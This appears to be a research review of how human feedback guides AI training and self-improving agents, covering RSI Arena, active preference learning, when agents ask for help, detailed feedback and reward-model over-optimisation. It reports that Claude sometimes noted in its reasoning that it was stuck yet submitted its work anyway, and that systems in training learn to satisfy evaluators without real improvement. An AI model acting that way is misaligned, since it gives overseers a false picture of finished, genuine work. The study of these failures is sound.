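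All ten gains also depend on the Stage 1 rating of the common reference, NVIDIA Instruct. That model joined the first arena only on the third day, and its rating is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. If the rating was too high by chance, every agent's model looked further behind in Stage 1 than it was, and all ten would seem to improve in Stage 2 even if nothing had changed.

This uncertainty is larger than the reported average gain of 44 points. Combining the intervals for NVIDIA Instruct from the two arenas gives a margin of error of roughly 130 points on that average, so the votes are compatible with no average improvement. The successes in "eight of ten" may not be independent, because a single error in the reference could have produced several of them.

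Comparisons among the agents' models are more reliable because they depend less on the reference. The DeepSeek-trained model rose by 132 points relative to the average model in each arena, with a margin of error of about 80. It was the only one of the ten whose change exceeded its margin. Some of that rise may also be luck, since the model that comes last in a noisy contest is often a little better than it looked.

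The two arenas also had different visitors and questions, and voters in the second seem to have cared more about length. Conference visitors who study language models may also judge answers differently from most people.

A better design would have let people compare each agent's old and new models directly. Detecting an average gain of 28 points would take about 1,200 decisive votes across the ten agents, somewhat more than the 1,002 collected in the Stage 2 arena. To isolate the effect of feedback, a second copy of each agent could work for the same three days without feedback, and voters could compare the two models. A third copy could get the same conversations with the votes shuffled, which would show whether the agents had learned from the votes or only from reading what people asked.

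### Related experiments without voters

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of RSI Arena. The closest parallel, from the same month, used no human votes. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a smaller base model, 32 GPUs and automatic scores on six kinds of task. The agents requested 255 full evaluations in 104 hours, whereas RSI Arena's agents got one batch of votes between two stages. Their model scored 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the assistant released by the base model's maker. On hidden tests, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9.

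That is a stronger benchmark result than any in RSI Arena, where the best model closed 87% of the gap after Stage 2. The agents, base models and budgets all differ, so frequent feedback may not explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also didn't ask people which assistant they preferred, and the weak correlation in RSI Arena's second stage suggests that people might not prefer the one with the higher benchmark score. They also found that agents often checked the format and difficulty of their training data but rarely whether its answers were correct.

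Agents had been much less successful a few months earlier. In *PostTrainBench*, published in March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for official releases, although each agent had only ten hours and one GPU. Success at post-training also doesn't mean that agents can do AI research in general. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (2026), Yi and Gosai tested 13 models on 45 tasks from across AI development. The best model closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score, and Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived.

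### Recursive self-improvement with human feedback

Huang and colleagues present their experiment as a step towards what they call recursive self-improvement with human feedback (RSIHF), in which agents do the development and users' judgments help decide what counts as better and what to work on next. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) had earlier argued for a closer partnership, in which people and AI systems do the research together. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. They argue that even experts can't reliably assess the most difficult work, so the model itself is the best available judge.

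RSI Arena wasn't recursive, because the agents themselves stayed the same. In *RSI-Prime* (2026), other researchers trained GLM-5.3, one of RSI Arena's ten agents, to be better at training other models. Its score on a later version of *PostTrainBench* rose by 32%, from about 36.6 to 48.2, though the training material overlapped with one of the tests. The benchmark was scored automatically. A recursive experiment with human votes would use the improved agent in the next round and ask people to judge what it produced.

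Later rounds would probably need more votes than the first. The gap between the best and worst of the agents' models fell from 208 adjusted rating points in Stage 1 to 132 in Stage 2. Neighbouring models in the Stage 2 ranking were about 15 points apart on average, and confirming a difference of that size takes about 4,200 decisive votes. The second arena collected roughly a quarter of that number across all its models. Huang and colleagues leave open when agents should ask for human input.

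## Can a system ask fewer and better questions?

In some experiments, a system that chose its questions carefully needed a tenth as many judgments as a standard one. In others, choosing carefully worked no better than picking questions at random. Nearly all the recent experiments used simulated people, so nobody knows how much work choosing questions carefully would save real reviewers.

RSI Arena used a simple method to choose which models to compare. Huang and colleagues paired models at random at first, but from the third day they paired models with close ratings more often. Usually 27 votes are enough to separate two models 200 points apart, so further votes are more useful on other pairs. A system in training must also choose which comparisons to show people, and an agent in the middle of a task must decide when to stop and ask.

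### Asking where reward models disagree

In active learning, the system chooses which examples people will label. For preference comparisons, the loop goes like this.

1. People judge a first batch of randomly chosen pairs of answers.
2. The developer trains several reward models on these judgments. The models start from different random settings, so they tend to agree where the data are clear and disagree elsewhere.
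3. The assistant writes several answers to a new prompt. For every pair of answers, each reward model predicts the chance that a person will prefer one to the other.
4. A person judges the pair on which the predictions disagree most.
5. The developer adds this judgment to the data, retrains the reward models and the assistant, and goes back to step 3.

One way to measure disagreement is expected information gain. With M reward models, where p₁ to p_M are their predictions that answer A will win and p̄ is the average prediction,

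gain = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

H is the entropy formula used earlier for noisy votes. H(p̄) measures the uncertainty about the person's choice. The second term measures the average uncertainty that would remain if the right reward model were known. The difference is how much the choice should reveal about which reward model is right.

Suppose four reward models consider three possible questions about red wine on a wool carpet.

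| Which answer is better? | Predictions for the one named first | H(p̄) | Average H | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water, or bleach | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Cold water, or the same advice reworded | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold water, or a professional cleaner | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The system should ask about the professional cleaner. It already predicts that people will reject bleach. All four models give each wording a 50% chance of being preferred, so asking about wording wouldn't change the models' relative probabilities. If the person prefers cold water to the cleaner, the combined probability of the two models that predicted this rises from 50% to 90%.

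Questions chosen by expected information gain may also be easier to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work in which this method led to easier questions than an older selection rule, because the expected gain is larger when the person is likely to have a clear preference.

A weakness of the rule is that it counts any disagreement between reward models, even about answers the assistant should never give. If the models disagree about whether bleach or boiling water does more damage, the system may ask a person to compare them. Double Thompson sampling mostly avoids this problem. It picks a reward model at random and takes the answer that model scores highest, then keeps picking models until one scores a different answer highest. A person then compares the two answers. Bleach and boiling water will rarely come up, because no model is likely to score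 either one highest.

### How many judgments does this save?

Christiano and colleagues used a simple version of the loop in 2017. They trained three reward models, sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. People had to judge under 1% of the behaviour, mainly because the reward model scored the rest. In a follow-up test with simulated answers, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. The researchers called their measure of uncertainty "a crude approximation", and three models are very few for estimating disagreement.

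The timing of the questions also mattered. When all of them came at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Later work at Google DeepMind, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), found much larger benefits. A small language model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the paper compared several rules for choosing two of them. With double Thompson sampling, about 3,000 comparisons matched the result of 30,000 in which the model wrote only two answers. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it used questions on poor answers.

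In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model with a system that wrote 16 answers to each prompt and requested a comparison of the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched standard training on 200,000. At two minutes per comparison, that would cut human work from about 6,700 hours to 670. They also project a thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons matching standard training on a billion. This projection is very speculative, because a billion is 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested with the standard method.

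Only part of the tenfold saving comes from better questions. In the standard method, every comparison used answers from the original model, whereas the new system kept learning and asked about its latest answers. A version that kept learning but chose pairs of answers at random also did much better than the standard method.

Both DeepMind studies used a larger reward model instead of real people. The model was trained on real human judgments, and it both made the choices and graded the results. A simulated rater like this reproduces some of the inconsistency in people's choices, but not their fatigue or the extra time they take over difficult questions.

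Results from other groups are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 language models and used an AI judge to label the selected pairs of answers. Double Thompson sampling, the best method in the 2024 study, raised the trained assistant's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while random selection raised it by 4.6. Two new rules, which select pairs with a large expected difference in quality, raised it by 12.0 and 12.7 points. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they beat random selection with 60,000.

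The likely reason is that the two studies used the comparisons differently. The 2024 study trained a reward model to pick the best of 100 answers, so the model had to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. Melikidze and colleagues trained the assistant directly on preferred and rejected answers, which seems to work best when one answer is clearly worse. Which comparisons are best to ask for therefore depends on how the developer will use them.

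The largest gain in that comparison, 13.7 points, came from a rule that required no judgments and assumed that a large model's answer was better than a small model's from the same family. This suggests that when the winner is so predictable, most of the benefit comes from the two texts and little from the judgment. But this rule was much worse than random pairs for training a reward model. Even the two new rules needed about 40,000 comparisons to train a reward model as well as the full set of roughly 60,000 did without active selection, a saving of only about a third.

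*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting which pairs of answers to judge had no significant advantage over choosing them at random, and made each round of training about 20 times slower. The paper tested only one selection rule, using AI judges and models with up to seven billion parameters. The rule also favoured pairs with a large expected difference, but all the answers came from the model in training and probably differed less than answers from 30 different models. Selection did help one weak model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when the pairs were random.

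In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) report that their method is more efficient than earlier ones on existing preference datasets. Recorded human choices are more realistic than simulated ones, but they can't show how people would cope with a stream of questions chosen to be informative.

### When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that lacks some information can guess, look for the answer, work on something else, or ask. The simplest rule is to ask when

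chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting a dangerous action through and 1 to a needless interruption, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. The calculation assumes that the person's answer would prevent the mistake, and it leaves out reviewer fatigue, which Turan models separately.

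If a person has only a fixed amount of time to answer questions, say ten minutes, the system could reasonably rank its questions by how much work each would save per minute of the person's time.

| Question | Chance the agent's guess is wrong | Time lost if it is wrong | Time to answer | Expected minutes saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I change the shared database format? | 10% | 480 minutes | 5 minutes | 9.6 |
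| Which currency should the report use? | 50% | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 |
| Is this experiment well designed? | 40% | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.4 |

All three questions are worth asking if the person has unlimited time. If the person has only ten minutes, they should answer the database and currency questions, and the agent should go ahead with its own experimental design. The database question comes first even though the agent is 90% sure of the answer, because a mistake would do so much damage.

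Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person and can also search records for what they need. An agent that has already asked should keep searching while the person is busy, as long as

chance of finding the answer × (cost of the person's answer + cost of waiting) > cost of a search

One example assigns a penalty of 0.1 to a search, 1 to a human answer and 2 to the expected wait. Searching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. That chance starts at 30% and falls with each failure, so the agent should stop searching after five failures.

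An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. It can do that work while it waits for a reply, but searching for the answer would take time away from it. In one case, the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%, even though asking early is more efficient overall. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore make them less efficient.

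The order in which a person should help with tasks can also change when another task arrives. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent but its missing information is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its information probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should help A first. If a task C that only a person can resolve is added, the person should help B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

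Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its total cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it on language-model agents that made purchasing decisions, with a scripted person answering their questions. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, its total cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored the other agents. When the person was always available, the reduction was little or nothing. The 11% figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the reduction varied a lot between them.

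The model assumes that people's answers are always right and that agents never act on a guess. It also assumes that an agent detects when information is missing, which real agents often fail to do.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 software and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Each task had three to five gaps where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a database question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying what counts as quick. Many gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. The agent could ask questions to an AI model that stood in for a person and supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps.

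Four leading models of early 2026 solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, depending on the model and the type of task. They solved between 1% and 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where its questions covered 61% of the gaps. Only 54% of its questions were relevant, so a real person would have spent a lot of time answering questions that didn't help. GPT-5.4's questions covered just 23% of the gaps.

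The success rates understate how well the models asked questions, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four in only 14% of attempts. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

The GPT models usually didn't detect that anything was missing and continued with a wrong assumption. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. A better measure of uncertainty might help the GPT models, but Claude also needed to act on the uncertainty it had already expressed.

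Training can teach a model to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks that it hadn't seen in training. Practice on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. But every gap in the benchmark had one definite answer, which the simulated person always knew. An agent doing research may have to ask questions that nobody can answer yet.

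### Confident mistakes and random checks

Choosing questions by uncertainty works badly when the system's predictions are confident but wrong. In the carpet example, the bleach question had an expected gain of zero because all four reward models gave a 95% probability that people would prefer cold water. If all four had wrongly given 95% to bleach, the expected gain would also have been zero, and the system would have had no reason to ask the question.

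Adding more reward models may not help. In both DeepMind studies, the reward models were small networks on top of the same language model, so they could share its blind spots. Agents that decide when to ask for help have a similar problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds that when agents pass difficult tasks to a stronger model, the benefit depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its real chance of success.

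Asking fewer questions saves less time if the selected questions take longer to answer. If they take three times as long, asking a tenth as many saves only 70% of the hours. Christiano and colleagues found that, for all but very short clips, the time people needed rose roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Informative questions might be quicker to answer, if people have clear preferences about them, or slower, if the reward models disagree mostly about long technical answers. Experiments with simulated raters can't show which is true.

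Selected questions also give a distorted picture of how the system is doing. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, a filter marks 100 as suspicious, and reviewers find faults in 30 of those. The 30% fault rate applies only to the marked changes, and the rate among the other 900 is unknown. For the same reason, a team can't confirm that a new model is better with only comparisons chosen for disagreement. It also needs votes on ordinary questions, and confirming a 10-point improvement still takes about 9,500 of those votes.

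The usual remedy is to check some items at random, however confident the system is about them. If reviewers check 50 of the 900 unmarked changes and find one fault, each checked change represents 18, so the filter probably missed about 18 faults. This estimate is very rough, since the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 96 missed faults, but reviewers could not make an estimate without the random checks.

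Random checks don't have to reduce learning much. If the system learns ten times as much from a selected question as from a random one, using a tenth of its questions for random checks reduces what it learns by about 9%. If selection is no better than chance, as Oh and colleagues found, the checks don't reduce learning at all.

A team can do the same with agents that never ask for help by having a person review a random sample of their finished tasks for assumptions the agent should have checked. This works well for finding the kind of mistake the GPT models made in the benchmark, where the agent failed to detect that it was guessing. It is much less efficient for rare faults. If 1% of the tasks contain a serious fault, reviewers need to check about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

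## Can each human answer carry more information?

People can give a learning system much more information than a vote carries in nearly the same time, because they spend most of that time reading and checking the work. In one experiment, marking the good and bad passages in two answers and giving reasons took only 9% longer than picking the better answer. It is less certain that systems make good use of the extra information.

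### Six ways to judge one summary

Suppose an agent writes a 400-word summary of a drug trial. It reads well, but it gives the daily dose as 50 mg when the trial used 5 mg. A reviewer spends five minutes checking the summary against the original paper and spots the mistake. The table shows six ways the reviewer could report it, with assumed times.

| Form | What the reviewer gives | Information, at most | Time | Bits per minute |
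|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | "The other summary is better" | 1 bit | 10 min | 0.1 |
| Ratings | Accuracy 2, clarity 5, completeness 4 (out of 5) | 7 bits | 5 min 15 s | 1.3 |
| Marked error | A highlight on "50" | 9 bits | 5 min 5 s | 1.7 |
| Correction | "50" changed to "5" | 15 bits | 5 min 15 s | 2.8 |
| Comment | "The dose is ten times too high. The paper gives 5 mg." | 53 bits | 5 min 30 s | 10 |
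| General rule | "Check every dose against the paper's methods section." | 53 bits | 6 min | 9 |

The vote takes longest because the reviewer has to check two summaries. Three ratings on a five-point scale hold about 7 bits (3 × log₂ 5), and a highlight that picks one word out of 400 holds about 8.6 bits (log₂ 400). The correction adds about six bits if 64 different doses were plausible. The sentences count as one bit per character, as before.

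These figures are upper limits, because some of a comment's bits only determine its wording. For example, "far too high" would have been nearly as useful as "ten times too high". The figures also don't measure how many summaries an answer can improve. In the last two rows, the rule is the same length as the comment, but it can improve every later summary instead of repairing just one.

### Marks and votes on nearly equal time

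*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of feedback that took nearly equal human time. Annotators read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. They took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds to choose it and also highlight passages, ticking reasons from a list. They marked about five passages per answer as disliked. The model that had written the answer then rewrote those passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the previous one.

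In human comparisons, the model trained on these edits rated 169 points above the model trained on votes, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large. The lead was almost as large with equal numbers of training pairs, so it isn't explained by the edits producing more pairs than the votes. The experiment used one small model (eight billion parameters) and 40 test questions.

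The annotators agreed moderately well on which answer was better, but they hardly ever marked the same passages. An annotator might therefore have criticised an unmarked passage if asked about it, so a system shouldn't treat that passage as approved.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) also found that marking errors took about as long as giving preferences, roughly six minutes per question. It cites a figure of about 15 minutes for writing a full answer. Its annotators agreed more about errors in defined categories, such as unsupported facts, than about which answer they preferred.

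More detailed feedback doesn't always help, though. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) describes a case in image generation where it brought no immediate benefit, possibly because of the model or the qualities people rated. A team with a fixed budget should probably test a form of feedback on a small scale before asking reviewers for thousands of examples.

### How a comment changes a model

Developers can train a reward model directly on votes, but they have to convert comments into a form they can use for training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues did this by having a model rewrite its work using the comments.

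1. A person comments on a summary, for instance that the dose is wrong.
2. A language model writes several new versions that take the comment into account.
3. An automatic method picks the version that seems to follow the comment best.
4. Training makes the original model more likely to write that version without being told.

With only 100 comments, this brought a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to roughly human level at summarising. In a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a system that learned from both comments and votes did better than systems that learned from either alone. For each text, the same worker voted, wrote a comment and wrote an ideal summary, but the researchers didn't adjust for the time each task took, so the systems weren't compared at equal human effort.

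Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also train a model on its own revisions, but give each revision a weight:

weight = score of the revised answer − average score of the first attempts

If 20% of first attempts are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.8 and a wrong one gets −0.2. Comparing revisions with each other instead would fail when the comments work best, because if every revision is correct, none is better than average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

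Their second method trains the model to predict the comment itself. A model that can predict "the dose is ten times too high" has learned something about where its summaries go wrong, even before it can write a better one.

On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, a model trained only on whether its answers were right solved 37% on the first attempt. Training on revisions raised this to 80%, and training to predict comments raised it to 88%. The gains were much smaller on competition mathematics problems, from 53% to 55% with revisions and 57% with comment prediction. When Song and colleagues replaced the comments with a bare "correct" or "incorrect", training on revisions worked less well, so the content of the comments mattered. But a much larger model wrote the comments, so the experiment did not measure human effort.

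Developers can also keep the whole comment in the training data. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on answers and the feedback they received, without converting the feedback into scores. This keeps the most information, but the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to respond to criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

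### Writing a rule once

A written rule can save more human time than a comment on a single output because an AI evaluator can apply the rule to thousands of outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this with short stories. A strong AI model stood in for the human expert and wrote detailed judgments of stories by a weaker model. The strong model then condensed ten of these examples into a scoring guide, which a copy of the weaker model used to score new stories during training.

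Letting the expert score every story gave the best possible result. Training with the guides achieved up to 35% of that improvement with around 3,000 expert judgments, about a fiftieth as many. Very few of these judgments went into writing the guides. Most were used to choose between guides and to check whether the stories were still improving, because a model in training eventually learns to score well without writing better. Revising the guide after the first round hardly helped.

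Training the scoring model on the expert's full written judgments worked better. It achieved about 80% of the improvement with a twentieth as many judgments, and all of it with a third as many. A scoring model trained only on the expert's numbers was easier to exploit. In a second task, planning safety experiments, training on full judgments achieved the whole improvement with a tenth as many. Scoring guides did no better on that task than the scoring model's original instructions.

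The comparison was with an expert who scores every output, not with votes, and no people took part. It shows that written judgments can get more out of an expert's effort, but it doesn't measure how many minutes a human expert would save.

### Signals that cost no extra work

People also reveal what they think of an output by how they use it, though some of these signals aren't strictly human input because people don't give them on purpose. If a doctor changes "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a summary before forwarding it, the system gets a full correction without having to ask for one. An edit is fairly strong evidence of a problem, since people rarely change text they are happy with. The lack of an edit is much weaker evidence that the text is right, because the doctor may not have noticed a mistake.

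An abandoned session is harder to interpret. Someone who closes the summary after ten seconds may have given up on it, found the one fact they needed, or answered the phone. Gaze is also ambiguous, since a long look at "50 mg" might mean that the reader doubts the number or is just copying it down.

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a small response when someone notices an error. Suppose a detector catches 80% of these responses and gives a false alarm for 20% of the passages where the reader notices no error. If readers notice an error in one passage out of a hundred, only about 4% of the detector's alarms will be right. Averaging over many readers would help, but the detector would still miss any error that readers don't notice. People also can't easily withhold these signals, so collecting them at work would raise serious privacy concerns.

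Chat messages are more informative because people often write what was wrong. But according to earlier work cited in *Feedback by Design* (2026), most of the usable feedback in chat logs consists of short retries and terse follow-ups, and only a minority of messages correct the model explicitly. Some corrections also reflect one person's needs. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. In that paper's data, an AI filter classified only 48% of the critical feedback as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

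### Would a brain–computer interface help?

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued that people communicate with computers far too slowly, especially when typing with their thumbs, and that a direct brain connection would help them keep up with AI. A reviewer with such a connection might pass on a detailed judgment as soon as they formed it, instead of reducing it to a click or a sentence.

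The main objection is that typing takes up little of the time. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, and they expect that an implant wouldn't let people communicate faster than they can think. Timings from CH-Wang and colleagues support this for reviewing. If annotators could have sent all their marks and reasons instantly, they would have saved about 36 of the 455 seconds, or 8%. They spent the other 92% reading two answers and deciding between them.

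A faster channel could save more time when people write long answers, but composing them is also mostly thinking, and anyone who can speak can already dictate. Brain–computer interfaces are much more valuable to people who can't speak or type. To make a large difference for other reviewers, an implant would have to speed up reading and understanding, which is far more ambitious than transmitting finished thoughts.

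### Do models use good feedback?

Even a perfect comment is wasted if the model doesn't act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A model tried to solve a problem. If it failed, a second model that knew the correct answer, and often the full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. Jiang and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks and estimated the accuracy each would reach if it used all the feedback.

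Every model fell short of its attainable score on nearly every task. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which is a shortfall of about five to seven problems. On graduate-level science questions, they ended 3 to 8 points below it. An AI classifier, which agreed with human checkers 96% of the time, examined the two strongest models' remaining errors on four of the tasks. In 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the model and task, the model had not followed clear and accurate feedback.

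Detailed feedback still helped. One Llama model reached 73% on the mathematics problems, 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Overconfidence, familiar subject matter and the length of the reasoning didn't explain the remaining failures, and different models kept failing on different questions. Preventing a model from repeating its earlier answers reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) suggests that old mistakes left in the conversation may be part of the cause, and describes models that ignore a comment, damage correct text, or fix one error and introduce another.

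Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without. Repairing a planted error is probably easier than solving a hard problem, so these figures don't show that the friction has gone.

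When the comments came from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. These results are less reliable because an AI judge decided whether an answer had dealt with the comment. This favours the model that had seen the comment, and the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check.

In the same study, a strong AI judge compared two versions of the larger model's answer, one written with user feedback and one without. In the real cases where only the version written with feedback resolved the issue, the judge preferred that version just 34% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge might wrongly conclude that user comments don't help, and discard them.

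### Does failure feedback steer self-improving agents?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. Usually the system picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random. A second model then reads the record of that attempt and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent carries out. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the random choice of task as a natural experiment. If the feedback steers the change, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the other tasks its predecessor failed.

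Of 145 modifications, 12 solved the chosen task, fewer than the roughly 16 expected if the choice had made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of ten percentage points, but it could have missed one of a few points. He also simulated changes that were no better than neutral on average, and keeping the successful ones was enough to produce a similar rise in scores. The agents' progress may therefore have come largely from selection and little from the content of the feedback.

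The feedback may still be useful. The system asks for general improvements, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. A change that removes a cause common to all failures would help the chosen task no more than the other failed tasks.

In He's controlled experiments, small models revised their own written instructions after seeing a failed question and its correct answer. One model then got that question right 20 percentage points more often than when it saw a similar failure from the same category. For a second model, the difference was 7 points and could have been chance. So some models use the details of a failure when they see it directly, though the feedback here came from tests, not people.

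Correcting the answer to the question shown didn't always improve the whole system. In one experiment, 14 of 27 revisions corrected that answer, but the average score fell by 19 points, mostly because the revisions broke answers that had been correct. Many of the revisions had damaged a line about the length and format of answers. When He protected that line in a later experiment, the losses were much smaller.

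Scores on new questions rose mainly when many failures had the same fixable cause, such as a planted rule to round every result to the nearest ten. Similarly, a comment about one wrong dose will help most if the agent got it wrong because it never opens the methods section, since fixing that habit prevents many other mistakes.

The models also sometimes misread the feedback. Another planted rule required counts to be written in words, so a model answered "five" where the test required "5". In half of the 12 revisions after such failures, the model's diagnosis was that it hadn't followed the rule. None of the 12 fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

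### When an instruction has two meanings

A model may follow an ambiguous instruction exactly and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a reviewer writes the rule "Give the dose that patients received". In 20% of trials, the dose rises over time, so the rule could mean the starting dose or the final one. An AI evaluator then applies the rule to 10,000 summaries, and another model learns from its verdicts.

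Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, proves a limit for cases like this. Let D be the share of cases in which the two meanings require different answers. The evaluator sees only the rule, so its verdicts would be the same whichever meaning the reviewer had in mind. The learner would therefore behave the same way too. In each disputed case, its answer can be right under at most one meaning, so its two error rates add up to at least D:

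error if "starting dose" was meant + error if "final dose" was meant ≥ D

At least one of them must be D/2 or more, which is 10% here. Another million verdicts from the same evaluator wouldn't lower this limit. The limit describes a worst case. A learner that happens to adopt the intended meaning could make no mistakes, but the verdicts don't show whether it has.

Anahtarci tested for such ambiguity with a small language model that labelled comments as toxic or safe. The instruction didn't say whether sarcastic attacks counted as toxic. For 29 of 100 comments, the model gave both labels a probability of at least 20%. Allowing for sampling error, this implied a worst-case error of at least 8.4%. With exact rules, this minimum was zero, as expected. It was also zero for a paraphrase of the ambiguous instruction, but only because the model nearly always favoured one label.

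The measured limit therefore describes one model's response to one wording. Anahtarci tried to connect the limit to two interpretations of the instruction, but the data didn't support this, so the 8.4% is not an estimate of how much people would disagree.

The limit also depends on where the verdicts come from. If the reviewer personally judges a few summaries of trials with rising doses, those judgments show which meaning they intended. Adding the four words "use the final dose" to the rule would also settle the meaning.

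## Can AI evaluators extend a small amount of human judgment?

An AI evaluator can learn from a few thousand human judgments and then score millions of outputs that no person has seen. But the scores become less reliable as the system being scored learns to satisfy the evaluator, so people still have to supply new judgments from time to time. Three methods are common, and people do different work in each.

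| Method | What people supply | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons of outputs | Thousands at the start, and more as the system changes |
| AI evaluator with written principles | The principles, and labelled examples to check the evaluator | Principles once, with revisions; labels at regular intervals |
| Assisted judgment | The verdict, after help from an AI | For every item that reaches a person |

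### What happens when a system optimises against a reward model?

A reward model saves work by generalising. If people have made a few thousand choices like preferring the blotting answer to the bleach answer, the reward model may give a low score to boiling the carpet, even though nobody judged that answer. The model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared. Training favours whatever scores well, including answers the reward model overrates, so the system drifts towards answers whose scores are least reliable, a problem called over-optimisation.

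The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised GPT-3 models against those smaller models, and then used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

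Their simplest way to optimise was best-of-n, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far this moves the system from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new system is than the old one to give the answers it gives. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

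quality = d(α − βd)

α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how fast the reward model's mistakes eat into the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β, and then falls, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. The table uses illustrative values, with α = 1 throughout. Quality is in standard deviations of the true score, and the original system is at zero.

| Answers to choose from | d | Quality with fewer human comparisons (β = 0.25) | Quality with more (β = 0.2) |
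|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
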